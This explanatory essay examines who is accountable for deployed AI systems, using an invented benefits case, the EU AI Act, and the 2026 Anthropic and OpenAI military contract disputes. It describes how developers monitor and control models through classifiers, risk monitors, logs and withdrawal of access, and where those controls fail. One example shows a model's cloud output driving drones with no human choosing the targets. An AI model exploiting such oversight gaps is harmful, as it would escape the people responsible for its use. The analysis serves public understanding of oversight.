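# Who is accountable for what deployed AI systems do: control, authority and human review

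## The parties involved, and the difference between control, authority and accountability

Accountability for a deployed AI system concerns who has to explain what it did and who bears the consequences. Lawyers, political scientists, philosophers and engineers all study the subject, but they do not always mean the same things by its main terms. Accountability is harder to determine for AI than for many older tools because several organisations usually share the work. One company trains a model, another runs it on its computers, a third builds it into a product, and a public body or business acts on the output. In response, laws and contracts often require a person to check the output. In 2026, AI companies and the US Department of Defense also had contract disputes over the division of roles.

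### An invented case

Suppose a regional agency that pays unemployment benefit wants to find claimants who no longer qualify. It buys a software product from an integrator, a firm that builds other companies' AI models into tools for a particular kind of work. The product relies on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to analyse and produce language. A developer trained the model, and a cloud company hosts it, so the product sends each claimant's file to the cloud company's data centre and receives a recommendation.

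Every night the product reviews the agency's benefit files and marks some claims "stop", with a two-line reason. An operations officer at the agency watches these runs and can pause them. In the morning a clerk opens each recommendation and approves or rejects it, and no payment stops without her approval. One morning she approves a recommendation to stop paying a man who is entitled to his benefit. A week earlier the developer had updated the model without telling the agency, and the new version classified his move to his sister's flat as a move out of the region.

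The arrangement is realistic enough that lawmakers have provided for it. Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses, including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The European Commission gives a system for assessing unemployment claims as an example. Chains of suppliers are also common. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-monitoring software that universities buy and that repackages Amazon's facial recognition.

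### Who can do what

The table sets out the parties to the benefits case. Different contracts, or a different country's law, would move some of the entries.

| Party | What it can do | What it may decide | What it must answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train, update or withdraw the model | Which uses its terms allow | The model's quality, to customers and regulators |
| Host (cloud company) | Run the model, keep logs, cut off the service | Who gets an account, and on what terms | Reliable service and secure data |
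| Integrator | Write the model's instructions and set the threshold for a "stop" | How the product works, within the agency's specification | Whether the product does what the contract promised |
| Deployer (agency) | Choose which files go in; switch the product off | Whether to use the product, and what happens to claims | Every decision on a claim, to claimants, courts and parliament |
| Operator (operations officer) | Watch the nightly runs and pause them | What the agency has delegated to her | Running the system as instructed, to her manager |
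| Reviewer (clerk) | Approve or reject each recommendation | Whether this claim stops | Her own checking, to her manager |
| Affected person (claimant) | Supply facts, complain, appeal | Nothing about the system | The truth of his own claim |

The claimant has the least power of anyone in the table and the most to lose. *Recital 58* of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes people who apply for or receive public assistance as typically dependent on it and vulnerable in relation to the authority.

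The Act has its own categories for these organisations. In *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, a "provider" is a body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a body that uses a system "under its authority". The integrator is a "downstream provider", because it builds a model into a system. The Act uses "operator" for any organisation in the chain, whereas the table uses it for the person who works with the system. Yesiltuna (2026) compares the texts and shows that earlier drafting referred to a "user" under whose authority the system runs. Both versions identify the deployer by its right to decide on the system's use, so an agency with that right is a deployer even if it has never seen the inside of the model.

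The line between provider and deployer is not always clear. The definition of a provider in *Article 3* also covers bodies that have a system developed for them, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the wording does not specify how much control or involvement makes a body the provider when it outsources development. If the agency had written a detailed specification and put the product into service under its own name, it might well be both provider and deployer.

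The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties a deployer will have once the high-risk rules apply. The agency would have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it, monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, and tell claimants that it uses the system on them. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the system is hosted and the cloud company holds the logs, the agency has less of a duty to keep them, which leaves less of a record for anyone trying to work out later what went wrong.

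### Five words that people run together

Control is the practical ability to shape, watch, change or stop what a system does. Authority is the recognised right to decide what the system is for and whether anyone acts on its output. For example, a cloud company could cut off service to a benefits agency that uses an AI model, but it has no authority to decide whether a claimant keeps his benefit. The agency has that authority, but it cannot look inside the model to see why the claimant's new address counted against him.

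A person or organization is responsible for an action and its consequences when others can fairly attribute them to it. Liability is narrower, meaning a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A party can be liable even if it did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

People use "accountability" more loosely than "control" or "authority". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about EU institutions, Bovens (2007) complained that the word had become a catch-all for good intentions, and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

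Bovens's definition distinguishes accountability from transparency and participation. Publishing error rates every month makes the agency transparent, but it is accountable only when a specific body can question the figures and respond to them. Consulting claimants' groups before buying the product is participation, because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what someone has already done. An appeal tribunal that can question the agency, rule against it and restore the man's payment meets every condition of the definition. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal or indirect. Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums, although many cannot impose a penalty, because a parliament can act on their findings.

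Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Control also includes orders, financial incentives and rules that steer conduct in advance, and none of these obliges anybody to explain anything to a forum. He therefore disagrees with scholars who equate accountability with control on the grounds that an agent is accountable to whoever can control it. Bovens was writing about power over officials, but the distinction also applies to power over a machine. The developer changed the agency's decisions on benefit claims by updating its model, but no procedure in the case required it to explain the change to the claimants. The agency will have to explain a decision whose cause it could neither see nor prevent.

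Five different parties can each have a different role in the case of the man's lost payment. The host has control because it could halt the service within minutes. The clerk has authority over this one claim because the agency delegated it to her. Responsibility seems to fall most fairly on the developer, which changed the model and told nobody. The agency is accountable because it must defend the decision before the tribunal. If the integrator promised in its contract to cover losses from wrong recommendations, it ultimately pays for the loss. These roles would shift if the facts were different. For example, if the agency had been warned about the update and ignored the warning, most people would hold the agency responsible instead of the developer.

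### Many hands, and many organisations

Forums had trouble finding the right actor long before AI. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can treat the whole organisation as one actor, as the tribunal does when it orders the agency to pay. It can call the person at the top, who answers for everyone and then questions subordinates. It can hold any one member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach.

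Applying the individual approach only inside the agency, however, identifies just the clerk and perhaps the operations officer. It misses the people who changed how the model handles addresses, because they work for another company and the agency's managers have no power to summon them.

Cobbe and colleagues adopt Bovens's definition and argue that much of the work on accountability for algorithms still focuses on one organisation at a time, although the systems come from supply chains in which typically no single actor has overall control. They add the idea of an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a party cannot see. Each party generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn. The developer in the benefits case may not know that its model is sorting benefit claims. The agency knows that, but not how the developer trained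 or tested the model. So nobody may know enough about both the system's development and its use to judge its risks.

Cobbe and colleagues think that commercial strategy, as well as complexity, helps create the horizon. Providers of AI services reserve the right to change or withdraw them at will, so they keep control long after the sale, but their contracts disclaim legal accountability for what happens when the services are used. Cobbe and colleagues also see a similar mismatch in European data protection law. The customer probably counts as the "controller" of the personal data, with the main duties, and the provider may count as a "processor" acting on instructions, even where the provider wrote a non-negotiable contract and determines most of what the product does. The EU's highest court has held that the facts outweigh such labels, but someone has to bring a case or open an investigation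 first.

This argument is based on how the services and contracts work, and does not measure how often harmed people fail to find anyone accountable. It also predates the final AI Act. Cobbe and colleagues objected that the draft could give a customer duties that only the original developer could meet, while giving the developer none. The final definitions count the developer of a general-purpose model as a provider in its own right, which partly meets the objection. But a rule that assigns accountability to a party without the relevant control still requires explanations from someone who does not have them.

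### In the loop and on the loop

The clerk is supposed to close this gap. Engineers call her a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an output before it takes effect. The operations officer is a "human on the loop", who watches a system act on its own and can intervene. People use these phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that "in the loop" can describe both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

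Baum and Laux replace the picture of a loop with a test of cause and effect, based on whether the process can still produce a decision without the person. If it cannot, the person's contribution is "constitutive", and the person is in the loop. If the process delivers a decision by default and the person can prevent, change or override it from outside, the contribution is "corrective", and the person is on the loop. They call the constitutive role a gate and the corrective role a switch.

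If the agency changed one rule, so that payments stopped unless the clerk objected within two days, her screen might look almost the same. But if she fell ill, everyone the software had marked would lose a payment, whereas under the old rule nobody would. A widely used scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, puts approval and veto on neighbouring steps, as though moving from one to the other were one more small increase in the machine's role. Baum and Laux argue that the move changes the person's role in kind.

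The clerk's role depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. She is a gate in the process of stopping payments, but she is outside the process of producing recommendations, since the software writes them whether or not she is at work. An integrator and an agency could therefore describe her role differently and both be right, so it helps to ask which process a "human in the loop" is part of.

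People on the loop also differ in when they can act. The operations officer watches a run in real time and can pause it before a particular claimant loses a payment. An auditor who samples last month's stopped claims can improve next month's decisions, but he is too late to help the man who moved in with his sister. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory form of oversight, in which someone sets limits beforehand and revises them with experience. One such limit could be that the software may never recommend stopping a payment because of an address alone.

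Review after the event can leave the reviewer with very little control. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback first and used it only once to update the assistant, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. They were supposed to correct the system but had almost no way to see a correction take effect, though eight tutors on one course cannot represent reviewers in general.

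Requiring a person's approval also does not guarantee that the person checks anything. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even if it has become routine, because nothing happens without it. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A clerk who approves every decision to stop a payment is not an overseer in this sense, even though no payment stops without the clerk's approval. One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn of a conflict between running a process and judging it from outside, and they suggest that an independent person review the overall pattern of decisions.

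They also ask whether the person's judgement is her own. A clerk who reads the claimant's file and then compares her view with the software's recommendation forms a separate opinion. But after two years of seeing mainly cases that the software picked out, she may have learned from it what a suspicious claim looks like, and this would influence her even when she disagreed with a particular recommendation. Her approval would then be a weaker check than it appears, although her causal role in the decision would be the same.

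The man who lost his benefit can ask whether the power to shape a system makes whoever holds it answerable for what the system does, which would give him a claim on the developer and the host as well as on the agency. He can also ask whether a required human approval makes the approver answerable. The clerk could have refused, and the payment would then have continued. Yet she may have had no realistic way of knowing that the recommendation was wrong, and Faas and colleagues warn that overseers can end up bearing responsibility for outcomes they could not effectively influence. If neither she nor anyone further up the chain is answerable, the case has what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for it.

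## What hosting and supervising a system allow a company to do

The man who lost his benefit has a stronger claim on the developer or the host if one of them could have noticed the mistake and stopped it. Whether either could have done so depends on the route his file took through the model and who ran the computers along the way.

### One request, step by step

Most hosted services put a request through a similar sequence, which starts with the host checking the account. The integrator's product sends the man's file with a key, a secret string of characters that identifies a paying customer. The host can see which account is calling, at what time and with how much text, and it can refuse the request or close the account. It cannot see who is using the integrator's product, so if the integrator serves forty agencies through one account, the host sees one customer.

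The file then reaches an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a smaller model that sorts text into categories such as "asks for help with a weapon". Whoever runs the classifier can block a request, flag it for later or change the threshold. A benefits file would pass through, because the classifier is built to detect forbidden questions and the agency's question is legitimate.

Next the model processes the file together with the integrator's standing instructions. The developer has normally trained the model to refuse certain requests, and this training is part of the model itself, so it applies wherever the model is used. Anthropic, for example, has disabled its Claude models from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit,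 2026). A customer of a hosted model cannot remove such restrictions alone. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, as Judge Rita Lin recounted in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

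An output filter checks the model's answer and can withhold it. It would not flag "Stop: claimant has left the region". The service may then log the request, the answer, the classifiers' scores and the model version. The version would be the most useful item for the man, since it could show that the reasoning about addresses changed a week before his payment stopped.

Employees of the developer or the host may also read some exchanges, typically ones a classifier flagged, and usually after the answer has been sent. They can suspend an account or tighten a filter, but they cannot recall the answer. Nobody would have opened the man's file at this stage, because nothing flagged it.

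Finally, the answer arrives in the agency's own software. From then on, the developer and the host cannot see whether the clerk read the file, whether she approved the recommendation or whether a payment stopped. The same text could be advice to a clerk, a test on old data or an instruction that another program carries out within a second. This is the technical side of what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon.

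None of these checks would have caught the error from the man's case alone. The developer could have caught it by testing the new version on ordinary changes of address, or by comparing how often the model recommended "stop" before and after the update. To make that comparison, the developer needs logs it is allowed to read, and its access to them depends on where the model runs.

### Four places to run a model

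The table compares four arrangements from the developer's side. The entries describe the usual position, and a contract can change most of them.

| Where the model runs | Can the developer update filters? | Can it read logs? | Can it withdraw access? | Can it learn the final use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | Yes, at any time | Yes, within contract and privacy law | Yes, within minutes | Only what the requests reveal |
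| Third party's cloud | If the host lets it run them | Often only the host can | Through the host | Less, since the host deals with the customer |
| Closed classified network | Only if people inside install the update | Not from outside | Not from outside; it can stop supplying new versions | Only if somebody tells it |
| Edge device, such as a drone or vehicle | Only when the device connects and accepts the update | Only if the device sends them back | Rarely, since the copy keeps running | Hardly ever |

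The closed network is the best documented of the four, because Anthropic and the US government have fought over it in court. Scientific American reported that in late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available for work up to the "secret" level on a platform run by Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments. Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

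The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how much of the protection in commercial Claude remains in Claude Gov. Commercial Claude has trained-in restrictions, safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguards are reduced to a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot stop or change anything. The usage policy still forbids certain uses, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of what the department does with the model. In an April 2026 appeals court filing summarised in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company likewise said that it has no visibility and no "kill switch" once the model is in place.

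A developer in this position can still learn about a use from people. The press guide *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology. What a developer can learn this way is limited because it depends on a partner's willingness to talk about classified work.

### Control before and during operation

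Two courts have disagreed about how much control Anthropic kept over the AI it supplied. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate what they sell. The department acted under two statutes, so two courts heard the challenges.

In California the government first relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside national security systems. In August 2026 Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and she ruled against the designation. In September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that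 these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

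Both courts can be right on the narrow question of control. Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude that is already running on a classified network, but it trained that copy and would train the next one. The customer can protect itself by testing each version before installing it, and Anthropic argued in its April filing that the Pentagon has the chance to do so. But testing reveals a refusal only on the kinds of task that the testers think to try.

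The benefits agency's model changed overnight because the developer could reach it. On a closed network, which the developer cannot reach, someone inside has to install the new version, so the customer at least knows that something has changed. The disadvantage is that the developer cannot see when its model has begun to make mistakes.

### What OpenAI said it would run for the Department of War

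In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, OpenAI claims to have found an arrangement that keeps the developer involved in the classified system. The models run only in the cloud, here meaning data centres that serve a classified network. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the technical controls around the model, and it runs and updates the classifiers. It does not supply versions without safety training or put models on edge devices. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke its terms.

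OpenAI did not name the owner of the data centres. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that, at the time of the deal, OpenAI's models were not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. If another company hosts the models, whether OpenAI can update a filter or read a log also depends on its terms with that host.

On paper, this gives OpenAI much more control during operation than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. A company that runs the classifiers can detect and block some forbidden uses, whereas Anthropic could only rely on its customer's promise. OpenAI itself argued that its limits were "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements. Outsiders cannot check this claim because OpenAI has released only excerpts of the contract. When The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) appeared in March, the company had not explained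 what the safety stack contained or how its experts could oversee such a large department.

The clerk in the benefits case is in the loop because payments stop only with her approval. OpenAI's description gives its employees no such role. The engineers are there to help the government, and the researchers to "help improve systems over time". The department would still get its answers if none of them worked for a day. In Baum and Laux's terms they are at most a switch, and much of their work would be changing the system after seeing how it had behaved.

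There would be too many requests for the company's cleared staff to approve each one. The Intercept reports that the department has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. If one in a hundred of them sent ten requests a day, that would make about 280,000 requests. An employee who spent thirty seconds on each could read 960 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take almost 300 cleared people with no other duties. The staff would have to rely on the classifiers to pick out the requests that deserve attention.

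Classifiers can check some of OpenAI's limits better than others. A request to compile a file on a named American contains most of the information a classifier needs to flag possible surveillance, but a request to rank twelve buildings by military importance doesn't show whether an officer will study the ranking or a program will pass it straight to a weapon. An anonymous source who knew of the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm that a person had reviewed a decision to attack before the strike, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. OpenAI's statement that its architecture lets it "independently verify" its limits is therefore too strong where a limit depends on what happens after the model delivers its output.

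The same source claimed that OpenAI's classifiers could not block a use which the government had judged lawful. But Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said in a post quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) that the department told OpenAI to "refuse whatever requests you want", provided that it did not try to govern military operations through usage policies. An earlier agreement lends her account some support. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when OpenAI put ChatGPT on the department's unclassified GenAI.mil platform in February, it accepted "all lawful uses" but kept the standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some prompts. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is a reason for doubt, though, because the department successfully defended excluding a supplier partly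 on the ground that the supplier's model refused requests. It is unknown how the department would react if OpenAI's filters blocked a request during a war.

### Whether cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI also wrote that its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". The reasoning is that a weapon that makes its own decisions in battle has to carry its model on board, because an enemy can cut its connection to a distant data centre.

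OpenAI's refusal to put its models on devices prevents their use in some weapons. A drone that must distinguish a tank from a tractor in the last seconds of its flight, while the enemy jams its radio, cannot rely on a model in a data centre.

Anthropic had already considered and rejected a similar compromise. According to the news site Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, Anthropic's models would have stayed in the cloud and synthesised intelligence before operations, but made no decisions to kill. Anthropic reasoned that the boundary between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now belong to networks that include data centres. Designers build them to survive alone, but a military will want to keep them connected to the strongest models for as long as it can.

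Much of the work that precedes a strike also happens away from the weapon. Glover, again relying on The Verge's source, lists identification, tracking and analysis among the steps that large algorithms carry out in the cloud. Transformer explains that drones of the kind already flying in Ukraine often use a small vision model on a cheap on-board computer to make split-second judgements about what the camera sees, while the rest happens in the cloud. The ordinary military uses of language models also run in data centres. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation as examples of what the department did with Claude.

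The people who told The Atlantic and The Verge about the negotiations were anonymous, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to find its rival's safeguard weak, but the argument can be tested without relying on their word. A model in a data centre could go through a night's satellite images and produce a list of forty coordinates. Another program could assign a drone to each, and at dawn the drones would fly there on simple autopilots. No drone would carry a language model, and jamming the link after take-off would not help the enemy. If nobody had examined the list, no person would have chosen the targets. Whether a weapon system is autonomous in the sense that worries people depends on whether a human selects or approves the target, not on where the computer is.

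The contest for voice-controlled drone swarms is a real but less extreme case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions for one team's entry. A person would still give the order, and OpenAI said the work complied with its usage policy. But the model would translate a commander's orders for a group of armed or potentially armed machines, so it could affect what they do without identifying any targets.

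So cloud-only deployment rules out one way of building an autonomous weapon but leaves others open. In the same document, OpenAI also cited its safety stack, the contract, existing law and its cleared staff. In the example of the forty coordinates, any protection would have to come from those other safeguards. Cloud-only deployment offers even less protection against mass surveillance, which needs so much data that, according to The Verge's source, it could hardly run anywhere but the cloud.

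A system is easier to stop when it runs in a data centre. Bloomberg Government observed that cloud networks can run automated decision-making but are also easier to control, or to cut off, when something goes wrong. This helps OpenAI only if it learns that something has gone wrong. The same feature worries the Pentagon. In the Anthropic litigation, the Justice Department argued that a supplier's restrictions could risk disabling military systems during operations, as Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

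### From the power to prevent to a duty to prevent

A company that trains, hosts or monitors a model can therefore prevent some uses and preserve evidence of others. This does not give it the right to decide what its customer does, just as the cloud company has no say over a benefit claim. The companies accept this for military uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He also said at the meeting that the department would let OpenAI build its own safety framework as it saw fit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). Amodei wrote in February that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies.

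Whether a company takes part in a customer's operational decisions by restricting its model can depend on timing. A company that announces before the sale what its model will refuse to do leaves the customer free to buy another. But if it cuts off the service halfway through an operation that depends on it, it has in effect made part of an operational decision, whatever the contract says about authority.

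A company can have duties even where it has no right to decide. In American law, and in other systems that descend from English common law, a bystander generally has no duty to stop one stranger from harming another, even if he foresees the harm and could easily prevent it. A duty arises only if he also has some tie to the danger, for instance because he helped to create it or took on the job of guarding against it. A professional relationship can also be enough. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Courts have not settled how far such rules apply to AI companies, and legal liability is a separate matter, but the same conditions help explain when a company has a moral duty in the cases here.

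The developer in the benefits case helped create the danger when it changed the model. If its tests or logs showed that the new version misread addresses, it had a duty to warn the integrator or restore the old version, though it still could not reinstate the man's benefit. The host that only checked accounts and ran the servers had no comparable connection to the danger. It had no reason to read claimants' files, and most claimants would object if it did.

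OpenAI has publicly taken on the job of checking whether the department crosses certain lines. If its classifiers flagged a pattern of forbidden requests and its staff did nothing, OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying that operations are the customer's business, because it had offered its supervision as a reason to accept the deal. Its duty would be to use the powers it kept to block, report and, if necessary, withdraw.

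Anthropic could not see what happened on the classified network, so it had to meet its duty beforehand by testing its models, warning honestly about known failures and, as a last resort, refusing to supply them. Amodei made this kind of argument when he said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that Anthropic would not "knowingly provide" a product that endangered soldiers and civilians.

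Tying duties to what a company knows rewards companies for not looking. A developer that could easily compare error rates before and after an update should not escape responsibility because it chose to keep no logs. But sometimes the customer's secrecy prevents the developer from seeing the results. Anthropic could not read the risk scores that the monitor on Claude Gov produced, so only people inside the network who can read them can have a duty to act on them.

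## Who has the right to decide: the terms of military AI contracts

A developer that cannot see how a military customer uses its model can still limit that use by contract. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build AI prototypes for the armed forces. Within months the department was asking for fewer limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all of the department's contracts for AI services, according to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

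Such a provision lets the department use a model in any way the law allows. A company can add its own limits, but they reduce the department's authority only if they forbid something the law allows.

### OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in February allow the department to use its models "for all lawful purposes". The next sentence bars it from using them to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

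Suppose the department wants a model to choose targets for a group of drones. If a law or policy already requires human control over that kind of attack, it forbids this use even without the contract. If no rule requires human control, the limit does not apply, and the use falls under "all lawful purposes". In both cases, the sentence in the contract does not change what the department may do. The contract treats other high-stakes decisions the same way, barring the model from taking over those that existing rules require a person to approve.

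A company usually cannot do much when a government department ignores its own internal policy, but under this clause the department would also be breaking a contract, and OpenAI could terminate it. Still, the clause the department agreed to is much weaker than the "red line" that OpenAI announced as its own principle in the same document. The red line rules out using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons and makes no exception for lawful ones.

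### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The content of the clause therefore depends largely on Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, explains the directive's categories. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An operator who can watch and halt the attack is "on the loop". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so the operator is "in the loop".

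The directive requires all of them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but it can then operate by itself, and no one has to approve each strike.

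For example, a commander who wants to destroy the air-defence radars in a valley might study the area, satisfy herself that all the radars there are military, check the rules of engagement and launch an aircraft that circles for two hours and attacks any radar it detects. She does not know how many it will find, and nobody approves the individual attacks. She could still meet the standard by judging carefully whether to launch.

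The military has reasons for this flexibility. A ship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a rule requiring approval for each shot could leave it defenceless. But the department decides how much judgement a particular weapon needs, and a supplier cannot tell from the word "appropriate" what it will decide.

Another problem with OpenAI's clause is that it applies where a rule requires "human control", while the directive requires "human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control of the weapon. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the directive never triggers the clause. OpenAI could reply that the parties used "control" loosely and had the directive in mind, since the contract cites it in the next sentence. Even if OpenAI won, the department would only have to meet a standard that some autonomous weapons can satisfy.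 The clause sets a firmer limit where another policy requires a person to decide. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, for instance, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

It is also unclear whether a model in a data centre is part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the government should update its definition of a weapon system so that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as one in its own right. Under a narrower definition, a model that listed forty coordinates overnight might fall outside the rules on autonomous weapons because it only produced a list.

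### Whether the contract fixes the rules

According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

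The deadline fell in early September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still called the update pending. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read, and they can't be sure it is still in force. Congress may know more, because the law requires the secretary to notify its defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made.

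OpenAI claims that the department would have to keep to the current standards on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if the government later loosened them, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today".

The published wording supports this only in part. The contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence that requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. If the new directive shortened the tests, OpenAI could reasonably insist on the old ones, which would meet one of Gallego's concerns. But the sentence on human control has no date and refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires, which a reader could take to mean the policy in force on the day of the attack. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the matter.

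If OpenAI is right that the contract fixes every rule as it stood in February, the department would remain bound by the 2023 directive. This would protect OpenAI against a weaker standard in future, but it would not ban weapons that select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike, because the directive already permits them.

Other Pentagon documents have already moved in that direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop" and envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

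Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. Doctrine also guides how forces work and does not repeal a directive. But the change shows why it matters whether "Department policy" means the policy of February 2026 or whatever it later becomes. The department can rewrite its policies without asking OpenAI, and the public learned of this change only because reporters obtained the document.

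### A firmer limit on surveillance

OpenAI got more from the department on surveillance. The original clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", so it too relied on existing law. After criticism of the deal, the parties added on 2 March that the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sources.

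This part of the ban goes further than requiring the department to follow the law. American agencies have bought location records and similar data without a warrant, and a contract that allowed every lawful use might have let them analyse such data with OpenAI's models. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

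The ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. If analysts searched foreign messages and the model also compiled information about Americans who appeared in them, the department could say it had not set out to watch those people. The added paragraph also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might use to argue that the paragraph forbids only what the law already forbids. That reading would be strained, because it would leave the specific reference to commercial data with almost no effect. The March additions did not change the clause on autonomous weapons.

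### Google's terms and the remedies left to a company

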